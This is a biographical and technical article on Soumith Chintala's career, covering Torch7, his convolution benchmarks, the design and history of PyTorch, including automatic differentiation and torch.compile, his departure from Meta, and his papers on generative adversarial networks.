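# Soumith Chintala: from Torch and NYU to PyTorch, Meta and Thinking Machines

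## Education and early work on deep-learning software

Soumith Chintala is an engineer and AI researcher from Hyderabad, India, who co-created PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use to build and train neural networks. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) reported that he became chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab, Murati's AI start-up, in January 2026. Before that he spent eleven years at Facebook, now Meta.

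### What a deep-learning framework does

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. It turns an input, such as an image, into an answer by multiplying and adding, and training adjusts the parameters in small steps until the answers improve. A deep-learning framework is software that handles the arithmetic, the parameter adjustments and the hardware support, so that a researcher can describe a network in a few lines of code.

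The data are stored in tensors, arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a tensor with three dimensions (colour channel, height and width), and a batch of 128 such photographs is a tensor with four.

The framework computes the gradient to determine which way to adjust each parameter. The gradient is the set of derivatives that measure how the model's error changes as each parameter changes. Suppose the derivative for one parameter is 2. Raising that parameter by 0.01 raises the error by about 0.02, so training lowers it slightly, and adjusts millions of other parameters by the same rule. Networks are arranged in layers, and the chain rule of calculus lets the program work backwards from the error one layer at a time, multiplying derivatives as it goes. This method is called backpropagation, and Deuschle's *End to end benchmarking of deep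 learning platforms* lists it among the fundamental concepts that such software implements. Most of the arithmetic runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of simple operations at once.

Most of the frameworks Chintala has worked on are open source, so anyone may inspect, use, change and share the code under its licence. On his personal page, he says his attachment to open source comes from "growing up without answers to all the questions I had".

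### From Hyderabad to Yann LeCun's laboratory

Chintala studied information technology at VIT, a university in Vellore, southern India, from 2005 to 2009. He then applied to graduate schools in the United States. According to a VIT alumni piece, 27 universities rejected him before New York University (NYU) admitted him, but the piece was written to encourage, so the number deserves some caution. Chintala also discussed these years on the podcast *Untold Stories of Open Source* in September 2022.

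At NYU he worked in the laboratory of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for vision. Profiles differ on whether he did a doctorate there. IQ.wiki's *Soumith Chintala* lists a master's from 2010 to 2012 and then doctoral work until 2016. AI Engineer's *Soumith Chintala* and the speaker biographies from Scale AI and the Linux Foundation list a master's in computer science and no further study. The evidence favors the master's alone, because the Scale AI biography also places him at a start-up and then, from August 2014, at Facebook, which leaves little room for four years of doctoral study. IQ.wiki's later dates may reflect the part-time research he continued at NYU while at Meta.

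LeCun's group specialised in convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, across an image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products, and a high total means the filter's pattern is present there. A convolutional network learns its features from data, whereas most pedestrian detectors of the time started from features that engineers had designed by hand.

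Sermanet, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2012), in *Pedestrian Detection with Unsupervised Multi-Stage Feature Learning*, built a detector of this kind. Chintala is the third of its four authors, with LeCun last. The group first trained the filters without labels, by minimising

$$\Big\|x-\sum_j D_j * z_j\Big\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1+\beta\,\|z-f(x)\|^2$$

Here $x$ is the image, the $D_j$ are filters and the $z_j$ are maps showing where each filter is active. The first term favours accurate reconstruction of the image. The second penalises activity, so the filters have to capture shapes that recur, such as edges and corners. The third trains a fast network layer $f$ to predict the maps directly, and that layer became the starting point for ordinary training with labels. The group also fed the outputs of both the first and second layers to the final classifier, so that it could use local detail and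 the overall silhouette.

On INRIA, a standard set of pedestrian photographs, the network had an error rate of 23.39% without either addition. Pre-training on unlabelled data alone cut this to 17.1%, the extra connections alone to 17.29%, and the two together to 10.55%.

The network's results against rival detectors were more mixed. It had the lowest error of any INRIA-trained system on the Caltech dataset for people more than 100 pixels tall, at 14.8% against 18.4% for the next best. For Caltech pedestrians of all sizes, its error was 90.9%, far worse than the best rival's 77.1%. Sermanet and colleagues suspected that it relied too heavily on fine detail, which small figures lack. They had also corrected missing labels in INRIA and changed the scoring formula. Together these changes moved their detector up one place, but they also published the scores under the old rules.

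It is hard to tell how much of this was Chintala's work. The sparse-coding method came from a 2010 paper that Kavukcuoglu, Sermanet, LeCun and others wrote without him. He was the second of three authors on a related 2012 paper about reading house numbers, in which the extra connections reduced error only from 5.54% to 5.36%.

In the laboratory he also maintained EBLearn, a C++ deep-learning framework, with Pierre Sermanet and LeCun until about 2012. According to VIT, he faced more rejections after NYU. He then worked at MuseAmi, a start-up, where he built neural networks for music and vision that had to run on mobile devices. In August 2014 he joined Facebook AI Research (FAIR), which LeCun had set up the year before.

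### Torch7

FAIR's researchers used Torch7. Ronan Collobert, Samy Bengio and Johnny Mariéthoz had written the original Torch in 2002 at IDIAP, a Swiss research institute, and Collobert, Koray Kavukcuoglu and Clément Farabet presented Torch7 in 2011. Chintala maintained Torch7 but was not one of its original authors. He writes that Google DeepMind, Twitter and Facebook all used it at its peak.

Much of this work involved teaching and helping users. In 2015, Chintala gave Torch tutorials at NYU, at NVIDIA's developer conference and at a major vision conference. He wrote on an older version of his page that he had posted thousands of answers to users on the Torch and PyTorch forums, and that this had taught him more about building machine-learning products than anything else.

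Torch7 users built networks from ready-made layers, each with a forward and a backward step. In the forward step, a layer combines its `input` and `weight` into an `output`. In the backward step, it receives `gradOutput`, the derivative of the error with respect to that output, and computes `gradInput`, which it passes to the preceding layer, and `gradWeight`, which is used in training to adjust the weights. These names appear in *Fast Convolutional Nets With fbfft* (Vasilache, Johnson and colleagues, 2014), which Chintala co-wrote at Facebook.

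In a simple layer, $y = wx$, with $w = 3$ and $x = 2$, the forward step gives 6. If `gradOutput` is 0.5, then `gradInput` is $w \times 0.5 = 1.5$ and `gradWeight` is $x \times 0.5 = 1$. Whoever wrote a Torch7 layer had to derive these two rules on paper and program them separately, because the framework did not work them out from the forward code. This was no burden for people who only combined existing layers, since Torch7 called the backward steps in the right order. But inventing a new operation took extra calculus and added another place to make a mistake. Such mistakes were often hard to notice, because a network with a wrong derivative still runs but learns badly.

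Users wrote their Torch7 programs in Lua, a small scripting language designed to sit on top of C code. Heavy arithmetic ran quickly in compiled C or on the GPU, and researchers could edit a script and rerun it at once, without the recompiling that a C++ framework like EBLearn required. But few scientists knew Lua, and the tools they used for handling data and drawing plots were mostly in Python. Chintala describes Torch7 as "a large project written in a niche language", and its successor, PyTorch, moved to Python.

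### Faster convolutions

Vision networks spent most of their computing time on convolutions. To speed these up, Vasilache and colleagues, a team of six at FAIR with Chintala listed fourth, used the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. In that form a convolution becomes number-by-number multiplication, so the program transforms the image and the filter, multiplies them, and transforms the result back. Mathieu, Henaff and LeCun had already used this method at NYU in *Fast Training of Convolutional Networks through FFTs* (2013), and Michael Mathieu was also on the FAIR team.

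The saving shows in the operation counts. Take $S$ images of $n$ by $n$ pixels, $f$ input channels, $f'$ output channels and filters of $k$ by $k$. Direct convolution needs on the order of

$$S f f' n^2 k^2$$

operations, and the Fourier route needs

$$S f f' n^2 + (Sf + ff' + Sf')\,n^2 \log n$$

Without the factor $k^2$, a large filter takes no more computation than a small one. The transforms add only a modest amount, because the program transforms each image and filter once and reuses the results many times.

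The team timed a first version, built on NVIDIA's FFT library, against NVIDIA's convolution library cuDNN in 8,232 configurations. At best, the Fourier version was 23.5 times faster with 13 by 13 filters and 5.3 times faster with 5 by 5 filters. With 3 by 3 filters it was usually slower, and at best 1.84 times faster. The gain shrank further on whole networks. AlexNet, the network that had set off the boom in deep learning in 2012, took 284 milliseconds with the Fourier version and 469 with cuDNN, but only 307 with a rival package, cuda-convnet2.

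NVIDIA's FFT library was closed-source, and NVIDIA had not tuned it for the huge batches of tiny images inside a neural network. The Facebook team therefore wrote a replacement, fbfft. It keeps small transforms in registers, the fastest memory on the chip, and fills in the zeros around an image as it reads, whereas NVIDIA's library needed a larger copy of the whole array. In tests with 3 by 3 filters, convolution with fbfft was on average 1.51 times as fast as with the first version. However, fbfft needed a lot of temporary memory and worked only with square sizes that are powers of two.

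Facebook released the code for free in two libraries, fbcuda and fbcunn. Its release of Torch modules in January 2015 drew attention outside the field, and Chintala's list of press coverage includes the *New York Times* and *Wired*.

### A public league table

Chintala had begun timing other people's convolutions before he joined Facebook. Ecosyste.ms' *convnet-benchmarks* entry dates his project of that name to 12 July 2014. The method was simple. He took well-known image networks, ran one full forward and backward pass in each library on the same machine, averaged ten runs and published the times. Socket's *convnet-benchmarks* page preserves a late version of the results, from which these are a selection, in milliseconds:

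| Library | AlexNet | OxfordNet |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA cuDNN, release 4 (16-bit) | 71 | 471 |
| Nervana neon (16-bit) | 78 | 254 |
| NVIDIA cuDNN, release 4 (32-bit) | 81 | 529 |
| fbfft | 104 | 1,092 |
| NVIDIA cuDNN, release 2 | 231 | 1,099 |
| Torch7's own code | 342 | 1,105 |

fbfft loses its advantage over the older cuDNN on OxfordNet, which uses 3 by 3 filters throughout, much as expected from the team's own tests. Designers of vision networks were moving to small filters, so each new generation of networks benefited less from the Fourier method.

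The table gave chip makers a public ranking on the workload their customers cared about, and they could freely run the code in-house to find out which layers were slow. Chintala claims on his page that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel Nervana treated the suite as a gold standard from 2015 to 2017. That is his own assessment, but Ecosyste.ms lists a copy of the project kept by AMD, and the successive tables suggest that the companies were competing on it. In an earlier version of *convnet-benchmarks*, Nervana led NVIDIA on AlexNet by 92 milliseconds to 96. By the later version, both had improved and NVIDIA was ahead.

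In April 2016, Chintala wrote in *DeepMark*, a GitHub post under the username soumith (2016), that he had started the benchmarks "to increase competition among frameworks", and that convolutional networks on GPUs had become 4 to 10 times faster in two years. He credited faster hardware and better algorithms from a long list of engineers he named, so the benchmarks can account for only part of the speedup. He also acknowledged that they left out speech, text and video, and proposed a broader suite, DeepMark, to cover them.

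One engineer complained in reply to Chintala that the tables mainly showed who could write the thinnest wrapper around cuDNN or a similar library. The figures support this. Torch7 took 342 milliseconds on AlexNet with its own convolution code and 81 milliseconds with cuDNN. Chintala agreed that this had become true, though it had not been so at the start. Yangqing Jia, who wrote the rival framework Caffe, expected all the frameworks to reach the same speed and thought the remaining differences in speed already mattered less than ease of use.

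## PyTorch and the years at Meta

Chintala helped start PyTorch at FAIR in 2016 and led it for most of the time until he left Meta in November 2025. A researcher writes the forward calculation in Python and PyTorch computes the gradients automatically, whereas anyone inventing a new layer in Torch7 had to work them out by hand.

### Automatic differentiation

Even a long calculation consists of basic operations such as addition and multiplication, each with a simple rule for its derivative. A framework that records the operations from input to output in a computation graph can combine these rules automatically using the chain rule, a method called automatic differentiation. PyTorch mainly uses the reverse mode, which applies backpropagation to single operations instead of whole layers. Paszke, Gross and colleagues, in *Automatic differentiation in PyTorch*, call this the most important form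 for deep learning, where training usually differentiates a single number, the error. One backward sweep then gives the derivative of the error with respect to every parameter.

Frameworks differ in when they draw up the graph. This program multiplies $x$ by $w$ until the result is at least 10:

```
y = x
while y < 10:
    y = y * w
y.backward()
```

With $w = 2$ and $x = 3$, the program multiplies twice, going from 3 to 6 to 12, so $y = xw^2$ and the derivative with respect to $w$ is $2xw = 12$. With $x = 6$ it multiplies once, so $y = xw$ and the derivative is 6. The graph for the same four lines therefore depends on the data.

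In a static framework, such as Google's original TensorFlow, the user first builds the graph and then runs it many times. A static graph with two multiplications is correct for $x = 3$, but it turns 6 into 24 when the program should stop at 12. To cover both cases, the user has to express the loop in special graph operations instead of Python's `while`. A dynamic framework such as PyTorch builds a new graph on every run, so the graph always matches what the program did.

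For $x = 3$, the last line starts with the final multiplication, $6 \times w$, which contributes 6 to the derivative for $w$ and passes the factor $w = 2$ back to the 6. The multiplication before it, $3 \times w$, contributes $2 \times 3 = 6$. The total is 12, as before.

PyTorch computes the gradient only for the path that the program took. For $x = 5$, the program stops after one multiplication, at exactly 10, and PyTorch returns a derivative of 5. If $w$ were slightly below 2, the program would multiply again and the result would nearly double, but the recorded graph doesn't include that jump.

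Many earlier systems kept the record on a "tape", a single list of all operations in order. In PyTorch, each result instead links to the operation that produced it, and `backward()` follows these links. The 12 links to the second multiplication, which links to the first. Unrelated calculations therefore stay separate, and PyTorch can free the memory used by any part of the graph that the program no longer needs.

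Python programmers often overwrite a tensor to save memory, which can destroy a value that the backward step needs. For example, the derivative of $y = \tanh(x)$ is $1 - y^2$, so PyTorch saves $y$. If the program then adds 3 to $y$ in place, the formula gives the wrong answer. PyTorch therefore gives each tensor's storage a version counter that goes up with every in-place change, and it stops with an error if the counter has changed since PyTorch saved the value.

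Dynamic graphs also made ordinary debugging possible. In a static framework, the Python code only describes a calculation for another program to run later, so a print statement in the loop above has no number to print. PyTorch computes each line immediately, which programmers call eager execution, so the user can print $y$ on each pass, pause the program in a standard debugger or plot an intermediate result. O'Reilly's *Why AI and machine learning researchers are beginning to embrace PyTorch*, an early interview with Chintala, noted that dynamic graphs appealed to people working with text and time series, where inputs can vary greatly in length.

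### Who built it

Work on PyTorch began among Torch7's volunteers. From late 2015, Luca Antiga, Andreas Köpf, Sergey Zagoruyko, Adam Paszke, Francisco Massa and Chintala separated Torch7's fast C code from Lua so that other languages could use it. Early in 2016 Paszke, a student at the University of Warsaw, asked Chintala about internships. Chintala recounts in *PyTorch's design origins* (2023) that the whole Torch team at FAIR then consisted of about three people: Gregory Chanan, Trevor Killeen and himself. He invited Paszke to spend the internship building the next Torch. Sam Gross, who was between projects, and Zeming Lin, who admired the Japanese framework Chainer, joined full-time. Natalia Gimelshein and Adam Lerer helped part-time.

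They kept Torch7's C code for the arithmetic and converted its library of layers to Python automatically, so that users could carry over their old models. They wrote everything else from scratch. In a March 2017 reply in the forum thread *PyTorch Tutorial for Deep Learning Researchers*, Chintala described more than a month of design work among Gross, Paszke, Lerer, Lin and himself. He added that Zagoruyko had to pester them to let users call operations as plain functions, a feature they wrote at the last minute. Chintala posted an alpha version in September 2016, and the public release followed in January 2017.

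Earlier projects had already used PyTorch's central idea. Dougal Maclaurin, David Duvenaud, Matt Johnson and Ryan Adams had written HIPS autograd, which differentiates ordinary Python code that uses the numerical library NumPy. Alex Wiltschko and Clément Farabet brought the approach to Lua with torch-autograd, which Twitter published. The company Preferred Networks had introduced the same "define-by-run" style for neural networks in Chainer. The PyTorch team named its module `torch.autograd`, thinking "autograd" was a generic term, and later apologised to Johnson's group.

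Some people have gone further and accused PyTorch's developers of copying Chainer. Chintala calls Chainer's design revolutionary and a strong inspiration, but he denies the copying. By his account, the two frameworks came to look alike because Chainer also took ideas from PyTorch. Chainer's first version required users to register a network's layers explicitly, for example by passing them all to a constructor. PyTorch let users write `self.conv = nn.Conv2d(...)` and registered the layer automatically. Chainer then adopted this idea, he says, along with the version counters. Chintala is an interested party, but he and his colleagues acknowledged the debt early. In their 2017 paper, they described PyTorch's differentiation as "heavily inspired by its predecessors", especially Chainer and torch-autograd. Preferred Networks, the company that developed Chainer, moved to PyTorch in 2019.

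Credit within the team is harder to divide. Paszke is first author of both the 2017 paper and the main PyTorch paper of 2019. Chintala is third of ten authors on the earlier paper and last of 21 on the later one, and research groups usually list the senior person on a project last. This fits his own description of his work, which ranged from design and management to documentation, releases and publicity. "Co-creator" is a fair title for him, and Paszke, Gross and Chanan have as good a claim to it.

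### Design principles and speed

Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019) set out four principles in *PyTorch*. PyTorch should feel like normal Python and work with Python's other tools. It should put researchers first, keeping the complexity of machine learning inside the library. Its speed should be "pragmatic", so giving up 10% of speed for a much simpler tool is acceptable, but giving up 100% is not. The last principle, "worse is better", is a slogan from the programmer Richard Gabriel. Here it means that a simple but slightly incomplete solution is better than a complete one that is hard to maintain, because the field changes so fast.

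Python is slow, so the team wrote most of PyTorch in C++, including the backward step. Python only chooses the next operation, queues it for the GPU and moves on without waiting for the result. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, the GPU took about three times as long to run the operations as the CPU took to queue them, so Python's slowness hardly mattered. PyTorch also keeps GPU memory for reuse, because returning it to NVIDIA's driver can stall the program. It frees a tensor as soon as nothing refers to it. Torch7 had relied on Lua's periodic clean-up, and its users scattered manual clean-up commands through their code in the hope of avoiding memory errors.

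The paper compared training speed with five other frameworks on one GPU. These are the results for four of them, in images per second except for GNMTv2, a translation network, which is in tokens (word pieces) per second:

| Framework | AlexNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | MobileNet | GNMTv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 1,547 | 119 | 212 | 463 | 15,512 |
| TensorFlow | 1,422 | 66 | 200 | 216 | 9,631 |
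| MXNet | 1,554 | 113 | 218 | 444 | – |
| PaddlePaddle | 933 | 112 | 192 | 557 | – |
| Chainer | 778 | – | 219 | – | – |

PyTorch was never more than 17% behind the fastest framework, and the largest gap was to PaddlePaddle on MobileNet. Its AlexNet figure varied by 316 images per second either way, so the near-tie with MXNet means little. Paszke and colleagues attributed the similar speeds to the frameworks' use of the same NVIDIA libraries for most of the computation, much as Yangqing Jia had predicted in the debate over Chintala's benchmarks. The numbers come from PyTorch's own developers and cover a single machine, but they show that a dynamic framework could be about as fast as static ones.

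According to the paper, the gain in ease of use is harder to measure, so it uses popularity as a substitute, citing the 296 submissions to ICLR 2019, a leading machine-learning conference, that mentioned PyTorch. Chintala's favourite example is a graduate student he met at a conference in 2017, who had been stuck for three years and was ready to graduate after three months with PyTorch.

### The case for static graphs

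A framework that has the whole graph before running it can rearrange it. Suppose a network computes $\tanh(ab + c)$ on large tensors. Eager execution takes three separate GPU operations, each of which reads its inputs from memory and writes its result back. A compiler with the whole graph can fuse them into one operation that reads each input once and writes only the final result. Eager PyTorch handles one operation at a time, so it can't fuse them, a limitation the 2017 paper already acknowledged. Static graphs are also easier to deploy because they can run on a phone or a server without Python.

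Facebook had the second problem itself. Its researchers used PyTorch while its products ran on Caffe2, a framework built by Jia's team, and models from one did not work in the other. In September 2017 Facebook and Microsoft launched ONNX, a common format for moving models between frameworks, and in March 2018 Facebook merged Caffe2 into PyTorch. PyTorch 1.0 was announced in May 2018 and the stable version came out in December, according to Chintala's list of press coverage. Version 1.0 included TorchScript, which turned a PyTorch model into a graph that could run without Python.

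TorchScript had two ways of getting the graph, both with serious flaws. Tracing ran the model once on an example and recorded the operations. Applied to the loop above with $x = 3$, it records two multiplications and repeats them for every later input, so 6 again becomes 24. Scripting translated the Python source code, including loops, but a single unsupported feature made the whole model fail. *PyTorch 2* (Ansel, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that scripting worked on 36 of 80 models from popular research repositories. It failed on all 46 from the Hugging Face library, because they return their results in a type of container that TorchScript does not support. The paper also mentions reports of engineers spending weeks or months converting one large model. Chintala counts five compiler designs before the team found one it was happy with.

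That design is `torch.compile`, which arrived with PyTorch 2 in March 2023. Just before Python runs a function, the front end, TorchDynamo, reads the function's bytecode, the low-level instructions that Python executes, and gathers the PyTorch operations into a graph. When it reaches code it cannot handle, it can end the graph, let Python run that part and then start another graph. The test `y < 10` in the example is a typical case, since the result depends on a number inside a tensor. TorchDynamo also stores the conditions under which a graph is valid, such as the shapes of the inputs, and checks them before reusing the graph. Another component, TorchInductor, compiles the graphs into fast code for the GPU or CPU.

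TorchDynamo worked on 74 of the 80 repository models and on all 46 from Hugging Face. Across more than 180 models on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, compiled models ran on average 2.27 times as fast as eager PyTorch when making predictions, and 1.41 times as fast in training. Much of the speedup came from fusion, which combines operations. On Hugging Face models at 16-bit precision, predictions ran 1.91 times as fast as in eager PyTorch with every optimisation on, but 0.80 times as fast when Ansel and colleagues switched off both ways of combining operations. The timings leave out the first few runs, when compilation happens, so they apply to models that run many times.

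So the critics were right that eager execution left a good deal of speed unused, but users still preferred it, and the static frameworks, including TensorFlow, adopted it too. PyTorch's answer to the speed problem makes debugging harder, because users can't step through a compiled graph line by line to find, say, the operation that first produced an invalid number. For deployment, a separate tool, `torch.export`, captures the complete graph and produces a model that runs without Python, though *PyTorch 2.0*, a 2023 Hot Chips conference presentation, acknowledges "some trade-off in user experience".

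### Leadership and governance

By his own count, Chintala led PyTorch for almost eight years in total. He left the role to work on robotics from 2020 to 2022. In *Leaving Meta and PyTorch* (2025), he explains that he returned when Lin Qiao, Dmytro Dzhulgakov and Dwarak Rajagopal left. All three had been important to the project in his absence.

In September 2022 Meta handed PyTorch to a new PyTorch Foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. This let competitors share in governing software they all depended on, but Meta's engineers still did much of the work. On the 2024 PyTorch 2 paper, 38 of the 49 authors list Meta as their employer. Antiga, one of the original volunteers, now chairs the foundation's technical council. In a review published by the PyTorch Foundation (2026), he put the cost of automatically testing PyTorch's code at more than $1.5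 million a month, with Meta and Amazon's cloud division paying the most. The council is trying to spread that cost more widely.

In May 2025 the foundation began to take in other projects, starting with vLLM, which runs language models efficiently, and DeepSpeed, which trains models across many machines.

### How widely people use it

In his farewell post, Chintala claims to have taken PyTorch "from nothing to 90%+ adoption in AI". He does not say how he arrived at the figure, or whether it refers to companies, researchers or models.

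An independent survey by the software company JetBrains and the Python Software Foundation covered more than 25,000 Python developers in October and November 2024. Of these, 38% trained machine-learning models or used them for prediction. Within that group, 66% used PyTorch, up from 60% a year earlier, and 49% used TensorFlow. Respondents could name several tools. The most common was scikit-learn, a library for simpler statistical methods, at 68%, so the group includes many people who may never use a neural network. Among users of Hugging Face's Transformers, the most popular library for openly available language models, 86% used PyTorch. Chintala's figure is therefore roughly right for people who work on current AI models but much too high for machine learning as a whole.

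TensorFlow has also declined more slowly than the "90%" figure suggests. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that PyTorch overtook TensorFlow on the competition site Kaggle only in late 2023, and that TensorFlow still leads in total imports.

PyTorch's position has grown stronger since. The PyTorch Foundation's *PyTorch Conference North America 2026* (2026) reports more than 3,500 attendees in San Jose that October, whereas Chintala remembers an early conference of 300. Around the same time, Google and Meta introduced TorchTPU, open-source software that lets PyTorch run natively on Google's AI chips, and Amazon released a public beta of the equivalent for its Trainium chips. Moving a model to Google's chips can take as little as changing the device name, although reaching full speed may take more work. Google created TensorFlow, so its support for PyTorch is perhaps better evidence of PyTorch's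 standing than any survey.

### Leaving Meta

Chintala announced on 6 November 2025 that he would leave Meta on 17 November. "I don't want to be doing PyTorch forever," he wrote. He did not want to spend decades tied to one project, like Guido van Rossum with Python or Linus Torvalds with Linux. He could have moved to another job inside Meta, but he wanted to do something small again and expected to regret never having tried anything outside the company. He also wrote that it was hard to give up the power of a position in which every major AI company and chip maker would take his call.

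He had been planning his exit with his manager, Aparna Ramani, for a year. By August 2025, while on leave, he had decided the team was ready because it was solving hard technical and personnel problems without turning to him. The people he named as ready were Edward Yang, Michael Suo, Alban Desmaison, Gregory Chanan, Joe Spisak and two colleagues he calls only John and Jana. Chanan had been on the Torch team before PyTorch existed, and Yang and Desmaison co-wrote the 2017 paper. Chintala also counted Jason Ansel, first author of the PyTorch 2 paper, among those now making the decisions.

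He contrasted this with his absence from 2020 to 2022, after which he was needed back. He expected PyTorch to keep its values but change somewhat in flavour, since he would no longer impose his taste on it. Releases have continued without him. The last version of 2025 was 2.9, and version 2.15 came out on 28 October 2026.

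## Research on image generation and household robots

From 2015 to 2017, while working on Torch7 and then PyTorch, Chintala co-wrote three widely cited papers on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce new images that resemble a training set. He later worked on robots that do household chores, mostly with Lerrel Pinto at NYU.

### Generative adversarial networks

A GAN has two networks. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$ and outputs the probability that it came from the training set and not from the generator. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method in 2014, with one objective for both networks:

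$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this value and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator gives a real photograph 0.9 and a generated image 0.2, the value is $\log 0.9+\log 0.8\approx-0.33$. If the generator improves until its image scores 0.6, the value falls to about $-1.02$. In the ideal end state, generated images follow the same distribution as real ones, and the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every image. However, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the classical conditions for reaching that state do not hold for neural networks.

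GANs often failed in practice. Some generators kept producing the same few images, which researchers call mode collapse. Others stopped improving because the discriminator had become too good. If it gives a generated image a 0.01 probability of being real, the gradient with respect to its raw score is only 0.01, so the generator barely changes. To avoid this, Goodfellow's group also proposed training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$, which raises that gradient to 0.99. This "non-saturating" version became the usual one.

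Early GANs worked for small images such as handwritten digits but not for larger ones. In *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks* (2015), Denton, Chintala and colleagues introduced LAPGAN, which generates an image in stages. One GAN makes a tiny image, the program enlarges it, which blurs it, and another GAN adds the missing detail. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the images grew from 8 pixels wide to 14 and then 28. Fifteen volunteers, who saw each image for two seconds at most, judged about 40% of LAPGAN's images to be real, compared with 10% for an ordinary GAN. The group trained each stage separately and no discriminator checked the finished image, so nothing enforced overall coherence. Emily Denton and Chintala are equal first authors.

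### DCGAN

In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015), Radford, Metz and Chintala went back to a single generator for the whole image. They tried many designs before finding a family, DCGAN, that trained stably on several datasets.

Ordinary vision networks of the time shrank an image by pooling, for example by keeping the largest number in each two-by-two block. DCGAN's discriminator instead uses strided convolutions, which move the filter two pixels at a time, so the network learns how to shrink the image. The generator does the reverse, doubling the width four times to reach 64 pixels. Both networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each unit to have mean zero and variance one. Without it, deep generators collapsed to a single output. Applying it to every layer made training oscillate, so Radford and colleagues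 left it out of the generator's last layer and the discriminator's first. They also removed fully connected hidden layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before.

They trained one model on about three million photographs of bedrooms, after deleting some 275,000 near-duplicates to make it less likely to memorise pictures. They trained another on 350,000 faces, found by searching the web for people's names. The generated bedrooms were convincing for 2015, though the same noisy textures recurred on the beds.

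The random numbers $z$ had a useful structure. Researchers had already shown that, in a network's numerical codes for words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Radford and colleagues took the $z$ vectors for pictures of a smiling woman, subtracted those for a woman with a neutral expression, added those for a neutral man, and got a smiling man. This was unreliable with single pictures, so they averaged the vectors of three pictures for each concept. In another experiment, they switched off the generator's features that were active on windows. Most windows disappeared from the bedrooms, and doors or mirrors often took their place.

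The paper's main aim was to learn, without labels, features that could be used to classify images. The group trained a DCGAN on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and fed the discriminator's features to a simple classifier for CIFAR-10. The classifier scored 82.8%, ahead of the best clustering method at 82.0% but behind a rival network at 84.3%. The features helped more when labels were scarce. With 1,000 labelled house numbers, the error was 22.48%, compared with 28.87% on validation data for a network of the same design that learned from the labels alone. Training still wasn't fully stable, since some filters collapsed in longer runs.

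### Wasserstein GAN

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, looked for the cause of the instability in the way GANs measure the difference between real and generated images. When the discriminator is as good as it can be, the original objective depends on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This measure compares the real distribution $P$ and the generated distribution $Q$ with their average $M$:

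$$JS=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[\log\frac{P}{M}\right]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}\!\left[\log\frac{Q}{M}\right]$$

Suppose the real data lie evenly along a vertical line of length one at $x=0$, and the generator produces the same line at $x=\theta$. The generator only has to learn $\theta=0$. Unless the lines coincide, $Q$ is zero wherever the real data lie, so $M$ is half of $P$ there and the logarithm is $\log 2$. The same holds on the generated line. So the divergence is $\log 2$ whether the lines are 5 apart or 0.001 apart, and its gradient gives the generator no direction. This matters for images because realistic pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, so the real and generated sets may hardly overlap.

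The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to move one distribution onto the other, where work is mass times distance. Here every point has to move $|\theta|$ sideways, so the Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$. It shrinks steadily as the lines approach each other, and its slope shows which way to move.

Finding the cheapest way to move millions of images is impractical, so the method uses an equivalent formula:

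$$W(P,Q)=\sup_{\|f\|_L\le1}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[f(x)]$$

The condition under the supremum means that the values of $f$ at any two points may differ by no more than the distance between those points. For lines with $\theta>0$, the best choice is $f=-x$, which averages 0 on the real line and $-\theta$ on the generated one, a difference of $\theta$. Without the limit on steepness, $f=-10x$ would give a difference of $10\theta$, and steeper functions would give even more, so the formula would have no maximum.

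A neural network called the critic serves as $f$. It can output any number, unlike a discriminator, which outputs a probability. Arjovsky and colleagues updated the critic five times for every update of the generator. To limit its steepness, they used weight clipping, which forces every weight back into the range from $-0.01$ to $0.01$ after each update. The generator then changes its images to raise the critic's score. The critic's gradient becomes more useful as the critic improves, which avoids the near-zero gradient that a perfect discriminator gives.

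They tested this on bedroom images with three generators. Both methods made good pictures with the DCGAN generator. When they removed batch normalisation and most of the filters, the standard GAN failed but the Wasserstein version still worked. A plain network without convolutions gave poorer pictures under both methods, and only the standard GAN suffered mode collapse. The critic's estimate of the distance fell as the pictures improved, so researchers could follow progress on a graph. The standard GAN's estimate often stayed near $\log 2$ while its pictures got better, which is consistent with the example of the lines. But the group judged quality by eye, and training could still become unstable at high learning rates or with Adam, a popular method for updating weights.

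Chintala is the second of the paper's three authors. The other two, Martin Arjovsky and Léon Bottou, had written the theoretical study behind it without him, so they probably did most of the mathematics.

### Did it fix the problem?

"Wasserstein GAN" calls weight clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint", the limit on the critic's steepness. A wide clipping range makes the critic slow to train, while a narrow one can make gradients vanish in deep networks.

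Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, confirmed that clipping caused trouble. It pushed weights to the two ends of the range and left the critic with overly simple functions. They replaced it with a penalty added to the critic's loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla_{\hat x}D(\hat x)\|_2-1)^2\big]$$

Here $D$ is the critic and $\hat x$ is a random point on the line between a real and a generated image. The penalty, with $\lambda=10$, pushes the critic's slope towards one at those points. Arjovsky co-wrote the paper, but Chintala did not.

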